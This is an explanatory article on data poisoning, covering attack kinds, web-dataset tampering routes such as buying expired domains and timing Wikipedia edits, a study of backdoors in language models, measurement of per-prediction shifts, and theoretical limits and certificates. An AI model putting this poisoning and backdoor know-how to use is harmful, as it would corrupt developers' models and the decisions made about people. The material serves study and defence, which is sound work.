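# How data poisoning changes individual predictions of machine learning models

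## Poisoning attacks and the change in a single prediction

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Most research on it concerns supervised models, which learn from records that each pair an input (an image, an email, a row of figures about a loan applicant) with a label giving the right answer. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit the labels closely. The developer then checks the model on test inputs not used in training, usually by counting how many it gets right, and deploys it on new cases. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these phases the training stage and the deployment stage. Poisoning happens during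 training, and its effects appear in deployment.

Poisoning can affect individual predictions very unevenly. A clean model is trained on the original data, and a poisoned model is trained by the same procedure on altered data. The two models may give nearly every applicant the same answer but disagree about one. The change in a single prediction therefore needs its own definition and measurement, separate from the change in average error.

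### How outsiders reach the training data

An outsider can poison a model when its developers rely on data or services they do not control. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes developers who collect training data from external repositories, fine-tune a downloaded pretrained model on such data, or outsource all training to another company.

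*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can cheaply tamper with training data taken from the web. Large image collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the domains on the list lapse, and whoever buys one can choose which pictures later developers download from it. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the collection for sixty dollars. Wikipedia's snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even after moderators revert it on the site. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined have adopted the integrity checks they recommended. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size, though Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain”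 That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, has since reported a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. In a label-flip attack, the attacker makes some labels wrong and leaves the inputs unchanged. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the inputs too slightly for a human reviewer to notice, and the labels stay correct. Clean-label attacks matter because attackers often can't control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software assigns the label.

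### Four kinds of attack

An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, aims to raise a model's overall error. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) imitated one by giving random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images of handwritten digits. At 20%, the accuracy of logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted pixel values, fell from 90.05% to 83%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 percentage points. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually catch indiscriminate attacks by watching standard performance figures, since the attacker is trying to make those figures fall sharply.

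In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the prediction on one chosen input without changing any others. The attacker might want one malware file to pass a filter, or one applicant to fail a credit check. This is nearly trivial if the attacker controls the labels. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a few poisoned records with the wanted label are enough to teach the model the wrong answer. Most research on targeted attacks therefore assumes the harder clean-label case, in which the attacker does not control the labels.

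*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) introduced the subpopulation attack, which falls between these extremes. It aims to change predictions for a defined group of inputs, such as people of a certain age and occupation. The attacker doesn't need to know who will be in that group. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes this attacker as aiming at a distribution of inputs, whereas a targeted attacker aims at particular points.

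A backdoor attack causes wrong predictions only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Khan and Abusaqer used a small white square in the corner of an image as the trigger and relabelled the training images that contained it. Their poisoned models assigned 96.67% to 100% of the test images with the square to the attacker's class. On handwritten digits, accuracy on images without the square changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. A backdoor attacker has to poison the training set and later add the trigger to the input that the model will classify.

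Poisoning differs from the use of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a normally trained model gets them wrong. Stickers on a stop sign, for example, can make a car's vision system misread it. Targeted poisoning changes the model instead of the input, a difference that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* Nobody can therefore find a targeted poisoning attack by inspecting the victim's input. The loan application is ordinary, and the cause of the refusal is in other people's records. Only the backdoor attack alters both the training data and the input.

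### The attacker's problem as a two-level optimisation

A targeted attacker has to choose records now so that a training run later, in someone else's hands, ends in the wanted prediction. Xu and colleagues write this as one minimisation inside another:

$$\min_{D_p}\ \ell\big((x_t, y_p);\, w_*\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \ell\big(D_{tr};\, w\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the target input, for example one photograph of an aeroplane, and $y_p$ is the label that the attacker wants for it, say "frog", instead of the true label $y_t$. The poison records are $D_p$, the whole training set including the poison is $D_{tr}$, and the model's parameters are $w$. The loss $\ell$ gets smaller as the model's output fits a label better. With the common logarithmic loss, the loss on "frog" is about 3.9 if the model gives that label a probability of 2%, and about 0.1 if it gives it 90%.

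The right-hand part describes the developer, who trains as usual without knowing about the attack. Training produces the parameters $w_*$, and "arg min" means that these parameters minimize the loss on the training set. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who looks for the poison that minimizes the loss on the pair $(x_t, y_p)$ after this training. The problem also limits the size of $D_p$. Xu and colleagues mostly allow 1% of the training set, which is 500 images for their set of 50,000.

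Other attacks change the attacker's objective but leave the developer's training problem the same. In the indiscriminate attack in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), the attacker maximises the loss over a whole set of untainted data, while the developer minimises the training loss. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) observes that the targeted version turns this max-min problem into a min-min problem, because the attacker now also minimises a loss, but one measured against a false label. A subpopulation attack can average the loss over the group, and a backdoor attack can average it over inputs that contain the trigger.

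Nothing in the formula limits changes to the other predictions. Xu and colleagues state that the attacker wants to leave them intact, but the quantity to minimise refers only to $x_t$. Any protection the others have comes from the small budget and from most of the training data still being sound. The problem is very hard to solve exactly. The poison affects the target only through $w_*$, so an exact search would have to retrain the model for every candidate set of poison records. Real attacks use shortcuts, such as treating most of the network as fixed. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an input is safe, since a better search might have succeeded.

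The single $w_*$ in the formula also implies that training always produces the same parameters, which is not true for neural networks. Their training starts from random parameters and takes the records in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Training on the same data with a different seed gives a somewhat different model.

### Measuring the effect on one input

Retraining noise is the change in a prediction when a developer trains a model again on the same clean data with a different seed. Researchers who study it across whole test sets call it churn, which *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) defines as the expected disagreement between the predictions of two models. The same paper shows that one cannot infer churn from test accuracy, because two imperfect models may agree on every case or disagree on many. Researchers have to determine the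 size of the noise by experiment, and every measure of poisoning has to account for it.

The basic measure is the per-instance shift, the difference between the poisoned and the clean model's output on one input $x$, averaged over training runs. With $K$ runs of each,

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^{\,\text{poisoned}}_k(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^{\,\text{clean}}_k(x)$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the output of the model from run $k$: a probability if the model classifies, or a predicted value, such as a price or a dose, if it estimates a number.

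For example, a lender might accept a loan applicant if the model puts the probability of repayment above 0.5. For one applicant, five clean runs give 0.58, 0.63, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.63, an average of 0.60. Five poisoned runs give 0.47, 0.52, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.48, an average of 0.48, so the per-instance shift is −0.12. Someone who compared only one run of each kind could have found a drop of anywhere from 0.03 to 0.19. The clean runs alone differ by up to 0.08, so a drop of 0.03 between two single runs would not have been evidence of poisoning.

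A flip is a per-instance shift large enough to change the predicted class or decision. The applicant's average falls from above 0.5 to below it, so this is a flip. Whether a shift causes a flip depends on the starting prediction as well as the size of the shift. A downward shift of 0.02 flips the decision for an applicant at 0.51, while a downward shift of 0.3 leaves it unchanged for one at 0.95. For applicants near the threshold, retraining noise alone can reverse the decision, and an experimenter without several clean runs would attribute those reversals to the attack.

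In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) adds exact copies of a target row, with the wrong label, to the training rows of 30 tabular datasets. Alparslan counts a flip only where the model was right without the attack, and repeats each attack with control copies that carry the true label, to separate the effect of the false label from the effect of an extra copy. A single poison row flipped 98.7% of the predictions of a random forest, 52% of those of CatBoost, another method built on decision trees, and 1.8% of those of logistic regression. The control copies flipped no predictions in these three models, even though each control required retraining, so retraining is unlikely to explain the flips.

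In Khan and Abusaqer's results, the random forest hardly lost accuracy with as many as 1,600 random label errors, but here one well-placed row is enough to change its prediction. Logistic regression shows the opposite pattern. The two experiments use different data and place the false labels differently, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, they give a reason to doubt that individual predictions are stable in a model that holds up well on average.

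For a single input, the attack success rate is the share of repeated training runs in which the attack produces the prediction the attacker wants. In the loan example it is four out of five, since one poisoned run still approves the applicant. Xu and colleagues measure it by training eight times from fresh random parameters for each target image. They count only the attacker's chosen label as a success, which is stricter than counting any wrong answer. Eight runs give only a rough estimate. Even if all eight succeed, the true rate could be as low as about 69%, by a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

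Other authors use the same name for other ratios. Alparslan attacks each row separately and reports the share of rows that flip. Khan and Abusaqer train one poisoned model per setting and report the share of images with the trigger that are put in the wrong class. A rate of 50% over retraining runs means the attack has an even chance of succeeding against one person. The same rate over many people may mean that it always succeeds against half of them and never against the rest, and Xu and colleagues found wide differences between images. The clean baseline also matters, because if clean models already give the attacker's label in two runs out of eight, five successes in eight are a gain of three.

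The remaining measure is the smallest poisoning budget that causes a flip. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) apply it to groups in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They define the difficulty of an attack as the size of the smallest poison set that makes the model misclassify at least half the group, relative to the size of the clean data. They exclude groups for which the clean model already misclassifies at least half the members, because attacks on those groups would need no poison. Any figure found by experiment is an upper limit on the smallest budget, since a better attack might need fewer records.

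Noise also lowers the figure. If retraining alone flips a prediction in one run out of twenty, an experimenter who tries twenty budgets once each has a 64% chance of seeing at least one flip, even if the poison has no effect.

A poisoning budget can be measured as a share of the training records or as a number of records, and the choice can change the conclusion. With $n$ clean records and $p$ added ones, the share is $p/(n+p)$, which shrinks as the clean data grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with three seeds per setting. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor that turned the output into gibberish, and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text of the smallest model and 0.00016% of that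 of the largest. Measured by share, the largest model looks about twenty times easier to poison than the smallest, even though the same number of documents was enough for both.

Using several seeds helps most when the two sides of a comparison have everything else in common. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) uses ten training seeds for each of three train-test splits and compares methods only within the same split, so that a change in the test cases is not mistaken for a change in the model. Khan and Abusaqer had a clean baseline but used only one seed. On pictures of clothing, their random forest lost 0.7 points of accuracy with 5% of the labels wrong, but only 0.2 points with 20% wrong. On 2,000 test images, those losses amount to 14 and 4 fewer correct predictions. Both may well be mostly noise, which is impossible to determine from a single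 run.

### Ten thousand cases and one person

Suppose a clean model gets 9,000 of 10,000 test cases right. After poisoning, 300 cases go from right to wrong and 250 go from wrong to right. The poisoned model gets 8,950 cases right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, a net loss of 50 cases. But 550 predictions have changed, eleven times as many, and these changes affect the people concerned even though most of them cancel out in the accuracy figure. If 300 cases had moved each way, accuracy would not have changed at all. When there are more than two classes, other predictions may also change from one wrong label to another, which has no effect on accuracy.

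*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives a similar example, in which two models with accuracies of 90% and 91% may differ on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%. By the same arithmetic, a fall from 90% to 89.5% could involve anywhere from 50 to 2,050 changed predictions if there are two classes. The attack may not have caused all 550 changes. Retraining noise may account for most of them if two clean models trained with different seeds already disagree on 500 cases, but for hardly any if those models disagree on only 20.

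If a targeted attack causes one more error among the 10,000 people and changes nothing else, the model gets 8,999 cases right and its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.99%. That drop of 0.01 percentage points is a thirtieth of the standard error, which is 0.3 points for a test set of this size at 90% accuracy. The victim will rarely be in the developer's test set, and when they are not, the measured accuracy does not change.

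Alparslan's experiment comes close to this situation. It includes two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, which take the labelled rows as input at prediction time instead of training on them, so these rows serve as the training data. One poison row flipped on average 53% of the attacked predictions in TabICL and 65% in TabPFN. On the remaining test rows, Alparslan measured the AUC, which is 1 when a model ranks every positive case above every negative one. Averaged over the datasets, it changed by at most 0.001.

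## Mathematical limits on protecting a chosen input

A failed attack is only weak evidence that an input is safe, so learning theorists study how often the best possible training algorithm can still predict correctly when the attacker uses the most damaging poison possible.

### Learning guarantees and VC dimension

Most of this work builds on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the framework that Diochnos (2026) uses in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* to compare kinds of corrupted data. In this framework, training records and future cases come at random from the same unknown distribution, such as the population of loan applicants. The training algorithm, or learner, is judged against the best model in a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers. A model's error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. A class is PAC learnable if, for any chosen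 margin, a learner with enough records will, with high probability, produce a model whose error is within that margin of the best in the class.

The number of records needed depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some model in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, models that approve everyone whose income exceeds some cutoff can label a single applicant either way, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer, so $d=1$. Linear classifiers that weigh 99 figures about each applicant have $d=100$. Knowing the labels of all but one input in a shattered set does not help predict the remaining label, and targeted attacks exploit this.

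Without an attack, more training data lowers the limit on expected error. If some model in the class makes no errors, a learner that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 has an expected error of at most $d/(n+1)$ after $n$ records, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its complexity. For $d=100$ and 100,000 records, this limit is about 0.1%.

### An attacker who knows the target

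Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe the attack as a game. A training set of $n$ records and one target case are drawn independently from the same distribution. The attacker sees all of them, including the target's true label, and may replace up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training records with any others. The learner trains on the altered set without knowing which records were replaced or which case is the target. The attacker wins if the prediction on the target is wrong.

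The adversarial error is the probability, over the draw of the training set and the target, that some poisoning within the budget makes the prediction wrong. An adversarial error of 10% means that in one case in ten, the prediction is already wrong or could be made wrong by such poisoning. Each of these cases may need a different poison, so any single poisoned model may be wrong in fewer than 10% of cases.

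In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) showed when learning remains possible against such an attacker. They assume that some model in the class fits the clean distribution perfectly. If the number of records $b$ that the attacker can change grows more slowly than the training set, for example as $\sqrt{n}$, every PAC-learnable class remains learnable. One method is to train on a random subsample of $\sqrt{n/b}$ records. With a million records and 100 false ones, the subsample has 100 records and at most a 1% chance of containing any poison. If the attacker can foresee which records will be drawn, this method fails, so Gao and colleagues instead split the data into many parts, train a model on each, and predict by vote. The vote also yields certificates, which are proofs that a particular prediction cannot change if the attacker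 alters no more than a stated number of records.

Protection can fail, however, if the attacker controls a constant share of the data, even a small one. Gao and colleagues proved this with points on two parallel circles, one above the other. Points on the upper circle are labeled "yes" and points on the lower one "no", and the models are planes through the midpoint between the circles. To attack one point, the attacker reverses the labels on a short arc around it and on the mirror-image arc of the other circle. A steeply tilted plane through the ends of both arcs then fits the poisoned data perfectly. The poisoned data are indistinguishable from clean data correctly labeled by the tilted plane, so a learner that would classify the target correctly given such clean data gets it wrong when the data are poisoned.

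The attacker can target any point on either circle. Any learner that is a PAC learner without the attack therefore has an adversarial error close to 100%, given enough data. But the tilted plane misclassifies only the inputs on the two arcs, and the fraction of inputs there is two thirds of the fraction of training data the attacker controls. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data can target nearly every input, but each poisoned model misclassifies only about 0.07% of inputs.

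### The optimal error when some model fits the data perfectly

This result applies to learners whose error on clean data tends to zero as the data grow. A learner that accepts some remaining error can protect far more inputs. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that if some model in the class fits the clean distribution perfectly, the lowest achievable adversarial error is of order $d\eta$. This holds for every training set of at least $1/\eta$ records, the smallest size at which the attacker can change a record.

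The learner divides the data into about $7\eta n$ blocks, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. The attacker can change $\eta n$ records, which affects at most a sixth of the blocks, allowing for rounding. If fewer than a sixth of the models were wrong about an input before the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, so the majority vote is still correct. Each block has about $1/(7\eta)$ records, so by the 1994 result each model has an expected error of at most $7\eta d$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a sixth or more of the models are wrong about a random input before the attack is at most six times this bound. The adversarial error is therefore at most $42\,d\eta$.

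For the two circles, $d$ is 3, and a budget of 0.1% gives a bound of 12.6% instead of nearly 100%. Each block has about 143 records, however large the training set is. Models trained on so few records are too coarse to fit a short relabelled arc. With blocks of this fixed size, however, the models' error on clean data is not guaranteed to shrink as more data arrive.

No learner can improve on the order $d\eta$, because some distributions contain many rare inputs whose labels are unrelated. Hanneke and colleagues take $d$ inputs that the class shatters, give all but one of them a probability of $\eta/2$ each, and put the remaining probability on the last. With $d=100$ and $\eta=0.1\%$, there are 99 rare inputs that each make up 0.05% of cases, or about 5% together. In a training set of 100,000 records, each rare input appears about 50 times. The attacker may change 100 records, which is enough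 to relabel every copy of the target if it is one of the rare inputs. The other records contain no information about the target's label, so the learner can only guess.

The voting learner is harder to interpret than a single linear classifier, because a majority vote among linear classifiers is usually not linear. Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that returns a single linear classifier, but its guarantee is weaker, of order $d^3\eta$. They leave open whether a better guarantee is possible for such a method.

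### The same budget without a target

Attackers with no specific target can do much less. The mildest case is random label noise, in which each label is wrong with the same probability. Diochnos explains that such noise preserves the expected ranking of the models. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect model disagrees with 20% of them and a model with 10% error disagrees with 26%, so the better model still has the lower measured error. With enough data, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the truth.

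Deliberate corruption does make some error unavoidable, but not much. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two models of it. In malicious noise, chance decides which records the attacker may corrupt, and the best error that a deterministic rule can achieve is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. In nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole training set before choosing which records to corrupt, and the best error is $2\eta$. The VC dimension affects how much data the learner needs, but not these limits.

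The factor $2\eta$ comes from a short argument. Suppose the learner searches the whole class, however long that takes, for the model that agrees with the most records. The true model disagrees only with the false records, which make up at most a fraction $\eta$ of the poisoned data, so the chosen model also disagrees with at most $\eta$. On the original records, the two models can therefore differ on at most $2\eta$, with up to $\eta$ from untouched records and up to $\eta$ from records the attacker replaced.

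This argument also covers targeted attackers, who are nasty attackers with a specific target. Each poisoned model they produce is still wrong on at most about $2\eta$ of inputs, but they choose where those errors fall and can choose differently for each victim. In the example with 99 rare inputs, an attacker must change 26 of an input's 50 correct labels to outvote the rest, so a budget of 100 changes is enough to defeat three inputs, or 0.15% of cases. An attacker who knows the target needs to defeat only that input, which can be any of the 99, so about 5% of cases are exposed.

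For $d=100$ and $\eta=0.1\%$, the error is on the order of 10% with a target and 0.1% to 0.2% without one, a gap of 50 to 100 times. These figures omit constants that matter here. With its constant, the upper bound is $42 \times 10\%$, which exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The general lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues, $d\eta/32$ with a cap of 1%, is only 0.3%. Their construction gives a stronger bound in the example with 100,000 records, because the attacker can almost always relabel every copy of a rare target. Any learner then has an error of at least half of 5%, or about 2.5%, for some assignment of the true labels. This is more than ten times the 0.2% achievable under nasty noise.

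### Noisy labels and randomised learners

Often no model fits perfectly. For example, one applicant may repay while another with an identical file defaults. Theorists call this the agnostic setting, and they measure the excess error, which is the adversarial error minus the error of the best model in the class on clean data.

In the simplest example, a learner receives a million recorded tosses of a fair coin and predicts that one more toss will match whichever side came up more often. The attacker already knows the outcome of that toss and can falsify some of the records. The number of heads is within 1,500 of 500,000 in 99.7% of cases, so an attacker who can change slightly more than 0.15% of the records can nearly always create the wrong majority. The learner is then wrong almost every time, although blind guessing would be right half the time. With more tosses, an even smaller share is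 enough.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same data, has this weakness. As the coin's bias goes from 0 to 1, the learner's probability of answering "heads" should also go from 0 to 1. If it starts or ends at the wrong value, the learner has already failed. Otherwise, it rises continuously and equals one half at some bias. A theorem by Talagrand then implies that, at this bias, changing at most roughly $\sqrt{n}$ tosses, up to a logarithmic factor, can reverse the learner's answer for almost every sequence.

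A randomised learner can avoid such a sharp boundary by drawing about $1/\eta$ tosses at random and predicting their majority. With $\eta=0.1\%$ it draws 1,000 tosses, of which one is false on average. One false toss can change the majority only if the vote is nearly tied, and 1,000 tosses of a fair coin split exactly evenly about 2.5% of the time. The attacker therefore gains a few percentage points instead of nearly 50.

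For general classes, Chornomaz and colleagues built a learner that picks each model with a probability that falls exponentially as the model's training error rises. They proved that the optimal excess error is at least $\sqrt{d\eta}/36$ and at most $36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\log(e/(d\eta))$, so it is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ up to logarithmic factors.

The coin example also shows why no learner can avoid the square root. A learner that does well without an attack must nearly always answer "tails" when the probability of heads is $1/2-\sqrt\eta$ and "heads" when it is $1/2+\sqrt\eta$. With $\eta=0.1\%$, it has to switch from "tails" to "heads" as the probability of heads rises from 46.8% to 53.2%. The attacker can shift the apparent probability of heads by 0.1 points in either direction, which covers a step of 0.2 points. About 32 such steps fit into the range, so in at least one of them the learner's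 probability of answering "heads" must rise by about 3 points, which is roughly $\sqrt\eta$. At that bias, the attacker shifts the data in whichever direction makes the learner more likely to get the coming toss wrong. If there are $d$ unrelated coins, each accounts for only $1/d$ of the records, but the attacker can use the whole budget on the target's coin, so the effective budget is $d\eta$.

Chornomaz and colleagues showed how to turn any randomised learner into one that has the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers before choosing the poison. The new learner can draw one random number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if the number is below the original learner's probability of answering "yes". If poison can shift that probability only from 0.60 to 0.57, the answer changes only when the number falls between the two. An attacker who sees the number knows whether the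 attack will work, but cannot make it work more often.

The table gives the orders of magnitude for $d=100$ and $\eta=0.1\%$, with constants and logarithms ignored in the last two rows.

| Corruption of the training data | Best achievable error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | tends to 0 | 0% |
| Deliberate, in records picked by chance, no target | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 0.1% |
| Deliberate, in records the attacker picks, no target | $2\eta$ | 0.2% |
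| Known target, some model fits perfectly | order $d\eta$ | 10% |
| Known target, no model fits perfectly | order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ above the best model | 32 points |

More data does not help in the last case. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that every learner has a single distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many training set sizes.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

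These rates describe a share of inputs, while *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for each input. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean records from which some learner predicts the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability. According to the conjecture, an attacker who changes on the order of $N/n$ of the $N$ training records can reduce any learner to guessing on that input. With 50,000 training records, an input that takes 500 clean records to learn would tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned ones, and an input that takes 5,000 would tolerate on the order of 10. Wang and colleagues expect such differences within a single task. A handwritten 1, for instance, is usually easier to learn than an 8, which looks more like other digits.

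Proofs for three simplified tasks support the conjecture. In the first, there are $m$ equally common inputs with unrelated labels. A learner has to see an input to know its label, which takes on the order of $m$ records, and the attacker only has to alter the chosen input's copies in the training set, of which there are about $N/m$. The rare inputs of Hanneke and colleagues fit this pattern. In the second task, the inputs fall into $k$ perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to match labels to groups. This takes on the order of $k$ clean records, and the lethal dose is on the order of $N/k$.

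The third task is closer to real data. Each of $k$ classes is a round cloud of points with an unknown centre. Wang and colleagues define a quantity $\Delta$ that shrinks as the input's distances from its own class's centre and the next-nearest centre become more equal. They prove that learning takes at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ clean records, and that poisoning a share of the training data of order $\Delta/k$ defeats any learner of the kind they consider. Inputs near the border between two classes are therefore the easiest to attack.

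The general case remains a conjecture, but Wang and colleagues prove two results about any pair of distributions that imply different labels for the same input. The total variation distance between the distributions, $\delta$, is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Telling the distributions apart takes at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean records, and making data from one look like data from the other takes $\delta N$ changes on average. But $1/\delta$ is only a minimum, and the true number can be much higher when labels are noisy. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 4,000 clean tosses to identify the likelier side with 90% confidence. In a million tosses, the conjectured dose would then be on the order of 250, but the attacker would have to change about 10,000 tosses to erase the lead of heads. The conjecture therefore seems to hold only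 when labels are nearly free of noise.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture overestimates the power of indiscriminate attacks. Each test input may have a small lethal dose, but poison that works against one input may not work against another, and the poison needed for all of them may not fit in one training set. Average accuracy may therefore fall only slightly even when many inputs have a small lethal dose.

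### From the best learner to a trained network

None of these theorems identifies the vulnerable inputs of a particular trained network. The upper bounds apply to learners designed to resist poisoning, such as votes among thousands of small models, which developers rarely use. The lower bounds apply to distributions that theorists constructed to be hard, and real data may be easier. VC dimension is also a poor guide for neural networks because it typically grows with the number of parameters. For a network with millions of parameters, $d\eta$ exceeds 1 even for tiny poisoning budgets, so the upper bound guarantees nothing.

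Gao and colleagues added experiments to their proofs, testing four kinds of model, from nearest-neighbour methods to convolutional neural networks. The more accurate models were often more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. The researchers suggest that complex models fit individual training records more closely, which makes them easier to mislead about a single input.

Even for simple models, it is hard to calculate how much poisoning it takes to change the prediction for a given input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only change training labels. It proves that finding the minimum number of label changes needed is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The paper's method therefore computes a lower and an upper bound for each test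 point instead of the exact number.

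## Exact calculations and certificates for single predictions

The smallest poisoning budget that flips one prediction is hard to compute when training could produce any linear classifier, but for least-squares regression the calculation takes little more than sorting the training records.

### How far one label moves one prediction

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between predictions and labels. If the matrix $X$ holds the training inputs, one record per row, and the vector $y$ holds their labels, the coefficients are $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. The prediction for an input $x$ is therefore

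$$\hat y(x)=x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(x)\,y_i$$

So each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights $z_i(x)$ depend on the training inputs and on $x$, but not on the labels. Raising label $i$ by 1 moves the prediction by exactly $z_i(x)$, whatever the other labels are.

For a straight line through records with a single input variable, whose mean is $\bar x$, the weights are

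$$z_i(x)=\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}$$

If five records have inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their mean is 3 and the sum in the denominator is 10, so the last record has weight $0.2+0.2(x-3)$ in the prediction at $x$. Raising its label by 1 changes the five fitted values by −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average shift is 0.2, but the prediction at $x=5$ rises by three times as much, the one at $x=2$ does not change, and the one at $x=1$ falls. At $x=8$, outside the range of the data, the prediction rises by 1.2, which is more than the change in the label. These shifts include no retraining noise, because least squares always gives the same coefficients for the same data.

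If an attacker can change $k$ labels by at most 1 each, the prediction moves most when they change the labels with the largest absolute weights. At $x=8$ the five weights are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, so an attacker with two changes does the most damage by raising the last label by 1 and lowering the first by 1, which moves the prediction by 2.0. At $x=3$ every weight is 0.2, so two changes can move the prediction by at most 0.4.

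The same sum works for yes-or-no decisions if the labels are +1 and −1 and the model decides by the sign of the prediction. Suppose the five labels are −1, −1, −1, +1 and +1. At $x=5$ the prediction is 1.0, and flipping the last label lowers it by twice that label's weight, or 1.2, to −0.2, so one flip changes the decision. At $x=1$ the prediction is −1.4 and the most damaging single flip raises it by only 1.2, so the attacker needs two. These are the exact minimum numbers of flips, not just upper limits from the best attack found so far.

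The calculation covers only false labels. An attacker who alters the inputs also alters the weights, so the effects are no longer additive. For models without such a formula, influence functions give approximate weights of the same kind.

### Whose decision depends on a few labels

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) applied this calculation to real people's records in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*. Training labels can be wrong because of carelessness or discrimination as well as attacks, and they call the range of datasets that might have been collected instead "dataset multiplicity". In their opening example, a company trains a salary model on its current staff, and the model outputs a proposed salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If each woman in the data might have been underpaid by up to $10,000, the proposed salary could be anywhere between $68,000 and $83,000.

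Their experiments use ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. They trained it to predict whether people in Wisconsin earned more than $50,000, whether a lender approved a home loan, and whether a handwritten digit was a 1 or a 7. For each test case, they computed whether the worst choice of false labels could flip the prediction. The table gives the share of test predictions that false labels could flip.

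| Share of labels that may be wrong | Income | Home loans | Digits 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 32.2% | 20.6% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| 2% | 76.7% | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

If 1% of the labels could be wrong, almost half of the income predictions and more than a third of the loan decisions could flip. As with the adversarial error, flipping each person's prediction may take a different set of false labels, so any single poisoned model may flip far fewer. Random errors would usually not have this effect, since most of them would cancel in the sum. The figures apply to an attacker who knows the data and targets a particular person.

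The share of exposed predictions depends heavily on whose labels may be wrong. If any 12% of the income labels may change, no prediction is safe. If only Black people's labels may change, and only from low income to high, more than 95% of predictions are safe, mainly because fewer than 2% of the records belong to Black people. If only White people's labels may change, and only from high to low, more than 60% are safe. Meyer and colleagues also compared men and women in five states. In four of them, predictions for men were consistently harder to flip, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

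Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on large coefficients, made more predictions safe but cost some accuracy.

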